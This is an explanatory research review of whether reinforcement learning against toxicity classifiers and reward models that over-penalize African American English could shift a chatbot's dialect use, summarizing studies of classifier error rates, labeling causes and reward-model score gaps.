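# Does reinforcement learning against a biased toxicity classifier spread dialect bias into a model's writing?

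## What are the dialect, the classifier and the training method in question?

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar, sound system and vocabulary. A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive or offensive. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments, and language model developers use them to filter training text, test finished models and sometimes train models. Several studies have found that the classifiers over-flag AAE, meaning they score harmless AAE text as toxic more often than harmless text in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach as the default.

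Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model so that its replies score higher. If the classifier that scores the replies penalizes a dialect as well as abuse, the model can score higher by avoiding both, and it might then avoid the dialect even in conversations unrelated to abuse. No published experiment seems to have tested this whole process by counting dialect features before and after training, so most of the evidence covers only one step at a time.

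### The dialect

AAE follows its own rules and is not SAE with mistakes in it. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) describes it as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The resolution responded to a national controversy that began in 1996, when the school board of Oakland, California, proposed taking the dialect into account in teaching.

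"Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now. Linguists call this habitual "be". According to the *Survey chapter* on the dialect in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is good AAE because the arrangement recurs from church to church. The same sentence about a single pool is not, because that pool's position is fixed. Outsiders often miss this rule. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* criticizes a newspaper column whose author, himself African American, made a cab driver say "I be sayin' hello" while greeting someone. A speaker would more likely say "I'm sayin' hello". A language model can make the same mistake, and a simple count of "be" in its output would include the error as correct dialect.

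AAE speakers can also drop the copula, the linking verb "to be", but only in certain places. In "I don't think you ready, are you?" the first "are" is missing and the second has to stay. According to Pullum, the dropped verb must be in the present tense, for instance, and cannot be stressed, negated or first-person. AAE also has negative concord, the marking of one negation on several words, as in "I ain't never seen nothin' like it". Standard Italian and Cockney require it too. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon guide, describes negative concord as common across vernacular American English, whereas "ain't" in place of "didn't" is probably unique to AAE. A model that stopped using negative concord would therefore have moved away from many dialects at once.

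Older work uses "Black English" or "Ebonics" for the dialect, while newer work uses African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). According to ORAAL, these labels do not always cover the same speakers. In 1972, William Labov used "Black English Vernacular" chiefly for the speech of young people in the inner cities, while some scholars now use AAL for every way of speaking in African American communities. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) call SAE "White Mainstream English" to draw attention to whose speech came to count as standard.

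Computer scientists often use a tool to define the dialect. In one test, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) counted a tweet as AAE when a model of word use, built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data, gave it a probability above 80%. Mire and colleagues instead rewrote SAE questions and answers using ten grammatical rules and a set of phonetic respellings. Both kinds of text are called AAE, but a classifier may well treat them differently. Neither represents Black Americans in general, because many do not speak AAE and those who do commonly switch in and out of it.

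### The classifier

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. The classifier takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. It does not consider who wrote the text, to whom, or in reply to what, and the crowdworkers who labeled its training examples did not have that information either.

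Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, defines the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw normalized the scores against an artificial set of texts, half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. The score also does not measure how severe the offense is.

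Sap and colleagues give an example in which Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, although to an AAE speaker the first sentence is no ruder than the second. The two sentences are a matched pair, meaning that they have the same content but one is in AAE and the other in SAE. One pair is weak evidence, and the difference in scores here comes from a word, not from grammar. If a developer rewards a model with 1 minus the toxicity score, the SAE sentence gets 0.94 and the AAE sentence 0.05. The difference, 0.89, is the reward gap, which is the quantity that matters for training.

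A moderator who removes comments with toxicity scores above 0.7 treats scores of 0.10 and 0.25 the same, but when the score itself is the training reward, that difference always changes the reward. So a classifier could seem tolerable as a filter, flagging few harmless AAE comments, and still steadily push a model toward SAE.

Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The problem will continue after that. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

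### How developers train a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, replies in two sentences and stops.

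The first of those later stages is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but only on example conversations with good replies. Preference training comes next. People, or other models, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected replies, so a dislike of AAE among the people choosing could reach the chatbot without any scorer. Many recent models then go through more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

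Lambert describes preference training as "largely about *style* of language", so it is an obvious place to look for a change in dialect. He also holds that it generalizes across domains far better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. He is writing about making models useful, and it is an open question whether the same holds for a learned tendency to avoid a dialect. If it does, the model would also avoid the dialect on prompts unlike those used in training.

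A toxicity classifier can replace the reward model. Here, *judge* means whatever does the scoring, and *policy* is the standard term for the model being trained. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used 1 minus the Perspective score as the reward. More recently, *RL-IF* (2026), a paper about tracing the influence of training data, trained the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo with a hate-speech classifier as the judge, on sentence openings that were already somewhat toxic.

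A reward model scores the reply together with the prompt, so in principle it could favor a reply that matches the user's way of writing. The Perspective reward in the 2023 experiment depended only on the reply, so an answer in AAE would get the same toxicity score whether or not the user wrote in AAE.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a user asks for a line of dialogue about a neighbor who sings every morning. The policy samples several replies, meaning it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The judge scores each reply. The scores below are invented.

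| Sampled reply | Judge's score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| "She usually sings in the morning." | 0.97 | +0.24 |
| "She sings most mornings and I can't sleep." | 0.90 | +0.17 |
| "She be singing in the morning." | 0.80 | +0.07 |
| "She sings every morning, the stupid cow." | 0.25 | −0.48 |

The training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that replies scoring above the average become more probable and those below it less probable, roughly in proportion to the difference. (GRPO, a common algorithm, works this way; others compute the baseline differently.) The insult becomes much less probable. The AAE reply gains, but less than a third as much as the SAE reply with the same meaning. Once training has made insults rare, the average of the remaining three replies is 0.89, and the AAE reply falls below it, so training makes it less probable too. A classifier with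 a small bias may therefore have little effect on the dialect at first, and a larger one once most of the real abuse is gone.

A single score for a whole reply does not identify which words raised or lowered it. The update makes "be" and "morning" more or less probable together, and a feature that consistently lowers the score can be distinguished only over many replies. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* scored the text after every sentence, and its model reached lower toxicity in fewer training steps. Scoring this way would presumably also tie a biased classifier's penalty for dialect more precisely to the sentences that contain it.

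*Back to Basics* (2024) notes that a model trained only to maximize the reward becomes less coherent. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. In *Text Detoxification* (2025), for example, the reference is the model after SFT. A coefficient, β, scales the penalty. If the policy gives a reply twice the probability that the reference model gave it, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.28 at the β of 0.4 in *RL-IF*. That would outweigh the gap of 0.17 between the AAE reply and its SAE twin in the table. However, *RL-IF* used the classifier's raw output, which is not confined to the range from 0 to 1, as its reward, so the same β can restrain the policy more in one experiment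 than in another.

The penalty discourages the model from behaving differently from the reference model, so if SFT on example replies in SAE has already removed most of the dialect, the penalty helps keep it out.

Researchers often use perplexity to check for damage to a model's general command of language. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. If perplexity rises on AAE text after training but does not change on SAE text, the model has become worse at predicting AAE in particular.

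### Four outcomes

"Spreading dialect bias into a model's writing" could mean any of these:

1. The model uses dialect features less by default, on prompts that do not call for any particular variety.
2. It mirrors its users less, so that someone who writes in AAE gets an answer in SAE more often than before.
3. It loses competence, and writes poor AAE, or misreads it, when a user needs it to do either.
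4. It serves people who write in AAE worse, with more errors, more refusals or a colder tone than the same request would meet in SAE.

A model's default use of AAE, its mirroring of users who write in AAE, and its ability to write AAE can change independently. A chatbot that already writes SAE unless asked has almost no default use to lose, so an unchanged count of AAE features on neutral prompts would be little evidence that training had no effect. The chatbot might still have mirrored its users before training and stopped afterward. A model could also stop doing both and still be able to write AAE when asked. Whether less mirroring is a loss depends on what AAE speakers want from a chatbot, a question that Mire and colleagues leave to work with those communities.

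Worse service is the hardest outcome to connect to a toxicity score. A judge that scores only replies puts direct pressure on the model's own use of dialect (the first two outcomes), but not on how well it treats a user. Service could suffer only indirectly. For instance, the policy might learn that AAE in a prompt tends to come before low-scoring replies, and so give guarded replies to such prompts.

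Each outcome needs its own evidence. For the first, researchers can count dialect features in replies to neutral prompts before and after training. To test mirroring, they can give the model the same prompts in AAE and in SAE and compare which variety it replies in. Perplexity gives a first indication of competence, but only AAE speakers can judge whether the model uses "be" correctly to mark habitual actions. To test service, someone has to grade the content of the answers, because a reply in flawless SAE can still answer an AAE speaker's question incorrectly.

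## How often do toxicity classifiers wrongly flag African American English, and why?

In the best-known test, Sap and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on a public dataset, and it marked as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that human labelers had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English, the test's stand-in for SAE. The gap may be much smaller for other classifiers and other kinds of text, but it has been in the same direction in nearly every comparison.

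### Error rates on tweets

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on about 25,000 tweets that Thomas Davidson and others published in 2017, which crowdworkers had labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They trained a second on about 100,000 tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published in 2018, with the labels hateful, abusive, spam and normal. They then compared each classifier's output with the crowdworkers' labels on tweets left out of its training data.

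| Training data | Mistake | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017 | Marks a tweet offensive when labelers did not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, 2017 | Marks a hateful or offensive tweet as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta, 2018 | Marks a tweet abusive when labelers did not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, 2018 | Marks a hateful, abusive or spam tweet as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

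Both classifiers flagged AAE too often and white-aligned English too rarely. Used as a training reward, such a classifier would also penalize abuse less when the model wrote it in SAE. This bias does not show up in overall accuracy. On the Davidson data, the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), presumably because labelers had marked most of the AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier did too.

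The tweets "not called offensive" in the first row seem to include those given the harsher label of hate speech, so some of the mistakes counted there may not concern harmless text. But the percentages take the crowdworkers' labels as correct, so they miss any case where a crowdworker wrongly called a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets without toxicity labels. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In a separate collection of tweets from about 4,000 people who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The gap by race is smaller than the gap by dialect, which makes sense because Black authors write many of their tweets in SAE.

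Perspective API is harder to summarize. Sap and colleagues also compare two greetings: "What's up, bro!" scored 7% for toxicity, while an AAE version with a reclaimed form of the n-word scored 90%. These examples are extreme. In December 2018 the researchers scored whole collections of tweets and measured the correlation between toxicity and the probability that a tweet was in AAE (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one). It was 0.45 in the Founta dataset and 0.31 in the Davidson dataset, but only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets. The low correlation in the random sample means that dialect explains very little of the overall variation in Perspective's scores, but the average gap could still be sizable because AAE makes up a small part of such a sample.

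Later versions of Perspective may also behave differently. Jigsaw retrained it over the years without publishing a log of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that a later version labeled 49% fewer prompts as toxic than an earlier one did in RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) ran a similar test on five datasets, including the two above. They used a much simpler classifier, logistic regression on single words and short phrases, and applied it to tweets by people whose language was consistently "black-aligned" or "white-aligned" according to the same dialect tool that Sap and colleagues used. After training on the 2017 Davidson data, the classifier called 17.3% of black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets offensive, and it called 4.9%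 and 1.9% hate speech. With the Founta data, it called 17.8% of black-aligned and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets abusive. A dataset about harassment produced a smaller gap, 3.2% against 2.3%. Racism was the only category that went the other way. With one dataset, the classifier found it in 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones.

This confirms the result with a different method, but the evidence is not entirely separate because both teams used two of the same datasets and the same dialect tool. The finding is somewhat more credible because Davidson and Weber found the largest disparities in the 2017 dataset, which they had helped create.

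### How the bias gets into a classifier

Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so researchers usually search for tweets that contain particular words. The 2017 dataset started from about 1,000 terms in Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues explain that AAE is overrepresented because some terms common among its speakers appear on Twitter far more often than the rest of the list. Only 17% of the tweets in the dataset are labeled harmless. A classifier that learns from it is therefore trained on a lot of AAE labeled "offensive" and little ordinary AAE.

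The people who label the tweets often come from outside the community that speaks AAE. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the Founta dataset's labelers were in Venezuela, and that its creators did not consider whether this affected the results or whether the labelers understood English well enough. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Better-informed labelers alone may not solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, and the classifier trained on it still marked black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

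Labelers also usually see the text alone, as Perspective's did. To test how much this matters, Sap and colleagues asked three separate groups of crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw an automatic estimate of its dialect, and the third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect.

| Share of ratings of AAE tweets that answered "yes" | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
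|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. So context changes the labels, and a classifier trained on labels given without it will learn the harsher judgments. But the experiment probably overstates the effect of context alone, because the instructions told both informed groups that certain words, including the n-word, are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them. Some workers may have followed that hint or wanted not to seem prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment does not show how AAE speakers would have rated the same tweets.

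Context matters most for reclaimed words, which are slurs that the targeted group has adopted for friendly or neutral use. The main example is the form of the n-word ending in "-a". Davidson and colleagues point out that African Americans typically use it innocuously, whereas the form ending in "-er" generally remains a racist insult. Whether the "-a" form offends depends on who says it to whom, which the text of a tweet often doesn't show.

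A classifier trained on such labels learns to count a word toward toxicity if it appears more often in flagged tweets, even if the word is only a mark of the dialect. Sap and colleagues examined a simple word-based classifier trained on the Founta data and found that the reclaimed n-word and its plural counted most toward "hateful". When they removed all tweets containing those words, the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38. Removing other single words also made little difference. So the reclaimed n-word accounts for most of the link between AAE and "hateful", but no single word accounts for the link with "abusive".

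Outsiders cannot tell which of these causes applies to Perspective, because Jigsaw did not document who labeled its training data or how it chose the texts. Hartmann and colleagues therefore describe Perspective's bias against AAE as "measurable but not explicable". They do identify a mismatch between Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity and its labeling instructions as a likely contributor. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions accepted either one, so labelers could mark an AAE comment as toxic just because they found it rude.

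### Do the tweets differ in content?

AAE tweets and white-aligned tweets are about different things, and perhaps more of the AAE tweets really are abusive, in which case a higher flag rate would not prove bias. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted the Founta tweets by topic and found that certain topics were both disproportionately in AAE and disproportionately labeled abusive. This gives the concern some support, but it is also consistent with bias, since labelers may have misread those topics.

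The objection applies less to the false-positive rates in the first table, because they cover only tweets that labelers had not put in the category in question. Davidson and colleagues instead compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the reclaimed n-word, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. This test could show little difference for the classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, because those classifiers gave about 99% of the tweets with that word one of the two harmful labels, whichever group the tweets came from.

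The Founta classifier called 28.9% of black-aligned tweets hateful or abusive, compared with 14.1% of white-aligned tweets, a gap of 14.8 percentage points. The reclaimed n-word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words could explain at most about 3.5 points of the gap. Most of it must come from something else, which could include other swear words, real differences in content, and harmless features of the dialect. Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out differences in content.

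Matched pairs avoid this difficulty because both texts have the same content. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) scored two such pairs with Perspective, Detoxify (the open alternative trained on Jigsaw's data) and a version of Detoxify meant to be less biased.

| SAE text and its AAE counterpart | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify Unbiased |
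|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't forget you" → "Cant fuhgit you" | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" → version with the reclaimed n-word, "neva" and "ina" | 0.24 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.68 |

The first pair contains no slur or swear word, yet the reward gap is 0.20 with Perspective and 0.73 with Detoxify. A developer who replaced Perspective with Detoxify could therefore strengthen the pressure against AAE. The corrected version still has a gap of 0.52.

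A matched pair does not show which difference between the texts caused the gap in scores. "Cant fuhgit you" is misspelled by SAE standards, and a classifier might give a high score to any odd spelling, including a typo by someone who does not speak AAE. To separate the effect of dialect from that of spelling, researchers would need a third version with misspellings unrelated to the dialect. Pairs can also differ in register, since many SAE speakers would find "his ass" vulgar. And a few chosen sentences do not show how often a classifier makes mistakes on what people write.

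Resende and colleagues also tested the effect on a larger scale, with tweets, YouTube movie reviews and two collections of spoken interviews. They counted the expressions in each text that appear in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE, and controlled for grammar and for the types of words used. Texts with more of these expressions tended to get higher toxicity scores, even among texts with similar meanings. The effect was stronger in the online texts than in the interviews. Like most of the evidence so far, this result concerns vocabulary. There is strong evidence that classifiers penalize AAE words and spellings, but these studies do not isolate the effect of grammar, such as habitual "be" or a dropped copula.

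### What is replacing Perspective

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". It is not offering users direct help in moving to another service. The replacements are mostly language models. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to rate toxicity, and others use a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe according to a list of harms. Hartmann and colleagues note that with open guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harmful. In principle, that person could instruct the model not to treat AAE as a sign of toxicity.

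Evidence on how these systems treat AAE is thin and comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may do better. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) provides the most direct test. The researchers used software to rewrite statements that people had already rated for toxicity into ten nonstandard varieties of English, including AAE. The software mainly changes grammar, so the study tests a part of the dialect that the tweet studies mostly miss. Three small language models then rated each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped these ratings into three levels and checked how often they matched the human ratings.

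| Model | Accuracy on SAE | Accuracy on AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 | 61.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-NeMo | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63.9% | 60.0% |

All three models were about four percentage points less accurate on AAE than on SAE, but missing insults in AAE would lower accuracy just as over-flagging harmless AAE would. Every other variety also scored below SAE with every model, and AAE scored lowest only with Aya-23, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliar or clumsy rewriting in general. The AAE set had 799 statements and the SAE set 940, so the two accuracies do not cover exactly the same material. The study is good evidence that dialect changes a model's toxicity ratings, but weak evidence of over-flagging.

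*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared the emotions that models and human annotators detected in tweets. By the annotators' labels, the best-performing models falsely detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in tweets with many AAE features. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed joy at least 3.5 times as often in AAE tweets as in other tweets. A judge that labels harmless AAE as angry could easily rate it as more hostile too, although anger is not the same as toxicity. Mire and colleagues found that reward models, the more common judges in chatbot training, also tend to score SAE higher than AAE.

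There is more evidence about reclaimed slurs, a narrower subject than dialect. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts. One hundred posts contained the n-word, 100 contained a slur against gay men, and 100 contained "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the systems agreed with these judgments, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Over all the posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the n-word, where the best system, Llama 3, scored only 0.04 and nearly all the others scored below zero. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

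The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The community members had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not include that assumption. WildGuard's developers also built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. Chance and Chang therefore tried a second prompt that included the assumption and defined reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3 and WildGuard got worse. For ShieldGemma, they added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The probability of violation it gave to reclaimed uses fell by 0.13 on average, but the probability for derogatory uses also fell, by 0.06, so much of the improvement came from the model becoming more lenient overall. This suggests a developer cannot count on removing a bias by describing it in the prompt.

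Other research examines how classifiers treat mentions of different groups, regardless of dialect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited three guard models and four pretraining filters, which remove text before a model can learn from it, using sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The rates were 30.1% for sentences mentioning women and 19.4% for those mentioning men. The other two guard models had gaps in the same direction.

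Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. These percentages are not general error rates, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and only two students reviewed them.

The audit did not measure dialect, but one of its results bears on how guard models might treat it. Two of the three, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed moderately (a kappa of about 0.5) with a filter that only checks for words on a list of sexual terms and removes any text containing one. Some agreement is expected, because sexual words often appear in sexual content. But if the guard models rely partly on single words, they could penalize harmless AAE expressions for the same reason the older classifiers did.

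## Do the reward models that train chatbots share the bias?

In the largest test so far, all 17 reward models scored chatbot replies lower after software rewrote them in AAE. When people had written the AAE, some of the same models scored it higher than the other dialect and others scored it lower. A later study of ten newer models found only small differences, and which dialect scored higher depended on the task.

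Developers rarely train a chatbot on a toxicity score alone. A reward model's score combines everything that led people to choose one reply over another, including helpfulness, accuracy, tone and safety. If toxicity made up a tenth of that score, for example, Perspective's gap of 0.89 between "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" would shrink to about 0.09. But labelers who find AAE unprofessional could add a penalty unrelated to toxicity, so a reward model's gap could be smaller or larger than Perspective's.

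Reward models pick up preferences about style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of public rankings. The models' accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Some models also gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled a particular language model's writing. The study did not test dialect.

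### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In each comparison that a reward model learns from, call the prompt x, the preferred reply y₁ and the rejected reply y₂. Training adjusts the score r to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two replies' scores into the probability that the first reply is preferred. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every reply to one prompt would not change the probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions also lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone.

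The training pairs contain little AAE. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on samples from the public preference datasets behind 13 of their 17 models. The average probability of AAE was between 0.05 and 0.08 for every model, compared with 0.39 for a collection of human-written AAE texts. A reward model's score for an AAE reply is therefore mostly extrapolated from other kinds of text. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) add in *reWordBench* that preference datasets are usually small, which makes it easy for a reward model to learn incidental features of style.

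### Seventeen reward models and translated text

Mire and colleagues started with RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They removed the items that contained code, which left 1,843 of 2,985. They then used software to apply the grammatical rules and respellings described earlier. In previous checks, three AAE speakers had found each grammatical rule acceptable at least 91.4% of the time, and linguistics students who speak AAE had rated the respellings 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

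The 17 models were all openly available and had about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve were built to output a score. The other five were chatbots trained with DPO, which can also serve as reward models. Their score for a reply is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model.

The researchers first measured each model's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the better reply above the worse one. Accuracy was lower in AAE for every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", the better reply was a refusal. One model scored the refusal higher in SAE but scored the reply "1234" higher in AAE.

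This result does not show a preference for SAE, because both replies were in AAE. The 4-point loss may not even be specific to dialect, since rewording alone might cause a loss that large. When Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase RewardBench items in ordinary English, a reward model they had trained in the standard way lost between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the category. They used a different reward model and did not remove the code items, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

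The translation software also damaged some replies. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", the correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", because the software deleted the "is" before the 5. It also changed the meaning of one refusal, from "I cannot fulfill that request" to "I cannot fulfill no request". If a reward model gives such sentences a low score, the damage may be the reason.

Mire and colleagues then compared the scores for the two versions of each text using Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table below, positive numbers mean higher scores for SAE, and the averages are simple means over the 17 models.

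| Comparison | Average *d* | Range | Models scoring SAE higher | Models scoring AAE higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench replies, translated by software | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 |
| Tweets and other texts, written by people | −0.07 | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 |
| SAE or AAE reply to an SAE prompt | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 | 0 |
| SAE or AAE reply to an AAE prompt | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 |

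The last two columns count only statistically significant differences, so two models are missing from the second row. The first row and the last two rows use the software's translations.

The human-written set contains 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, with some transcribed speech and other online text. Mire and colleagues give it less weight because it doesn't resemble chatbot conversations. It has no prompts, so the reward models had to score each text as a reply to an empty message, and nobody knows how that affects the scores.

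That is a fair reason for caution, but the translated set has a problem that may be worse. Software produced its AAE texts from SAE originals, whereas in the tweet pairs AAE speakers wrote the originals and other people rewrote them in SAE. A reward model that simply gave lower scores to rewritten text would favor SAE in the translated set and AAE in the tweets. The results fit that pattern fairly well, although they also fit a moderate penalty for AAE that the awkwardness of the SAE rewrites cancels out in the tweet pairs.

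The dialect classifier's scores are another reason to doubt that the large gaps measure a reaction to AAE as people write it. The classifier gave the translated replies an average AAE probability of only 0.10, up from 0.06 before translation. So the models gave their most consistent penalties to text that barely registered as AAE, while text that scored 0.39 got no consistent penalty. The classifier was trained on tweets, though, and may work poorly on chatbot replies.

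Mire and colleagues see some support for their main result in a further analysis of the human-written texts. For 9 of the 17 models, texts with a higher AAE probability tended to get lower scores. However, these texts also differ in content, which matched pairs are meant to control for.

### Do reward models favor replies in the user's dialect?

The last two rows of the table test whether reward models give AAE replies higher scores when the prompt is in AAE too. These comparisons are also the closest to training, because the prompt stays the same and only the reply changes.

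All 17 models scored the SAE reply higher even when the prompt was in AAE. Writing the prompt in AAE reduced the average gap only from 0.62 to 0.57, and for a few models the gap stayed the same or grew slightly. If the models score human-written AAE the same way, training with one of them would discourage mirroring, the second of the four outcomes described earlier.

The test probably underestimates how much a user's dialect could matter, because the software left some prompts unchanged. "Can you help me interpret my blood test results?" and "Divide 45 by 9" are the same in both versions, so a reward model could not have detected AAE in either. The replies are also longer than the prompts and contain more of the odd spellings.

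A higher score for an SAE reply isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE.

### Ten newer models with the dialect in the question

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Yang used an edited version of ReDial, a benchmark of SAE reasoning problems and human-written AAE versions introduced in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). Each of the 1,200 problems appeared once in SAE and once in AAE, followed by the same correct answer. A reward model that responded only to content would score both versions the same.

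Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant gap. Five of these gave higher scores when the problem was in SAE, and three when it was in AAE. The direction also depended on the kind of problem. Averaged over all the models, scores were 0.43 points higher with SAE for programming problems and 0.14 points higher with AAE for planning problems. Scores for logic problems were slightly higher with AAE, and those for mathematics problems showed no clear difference. The models use very different scales, so these averages depend heavily on a few of them, but no task had a *d* above 0.25 in either direction.

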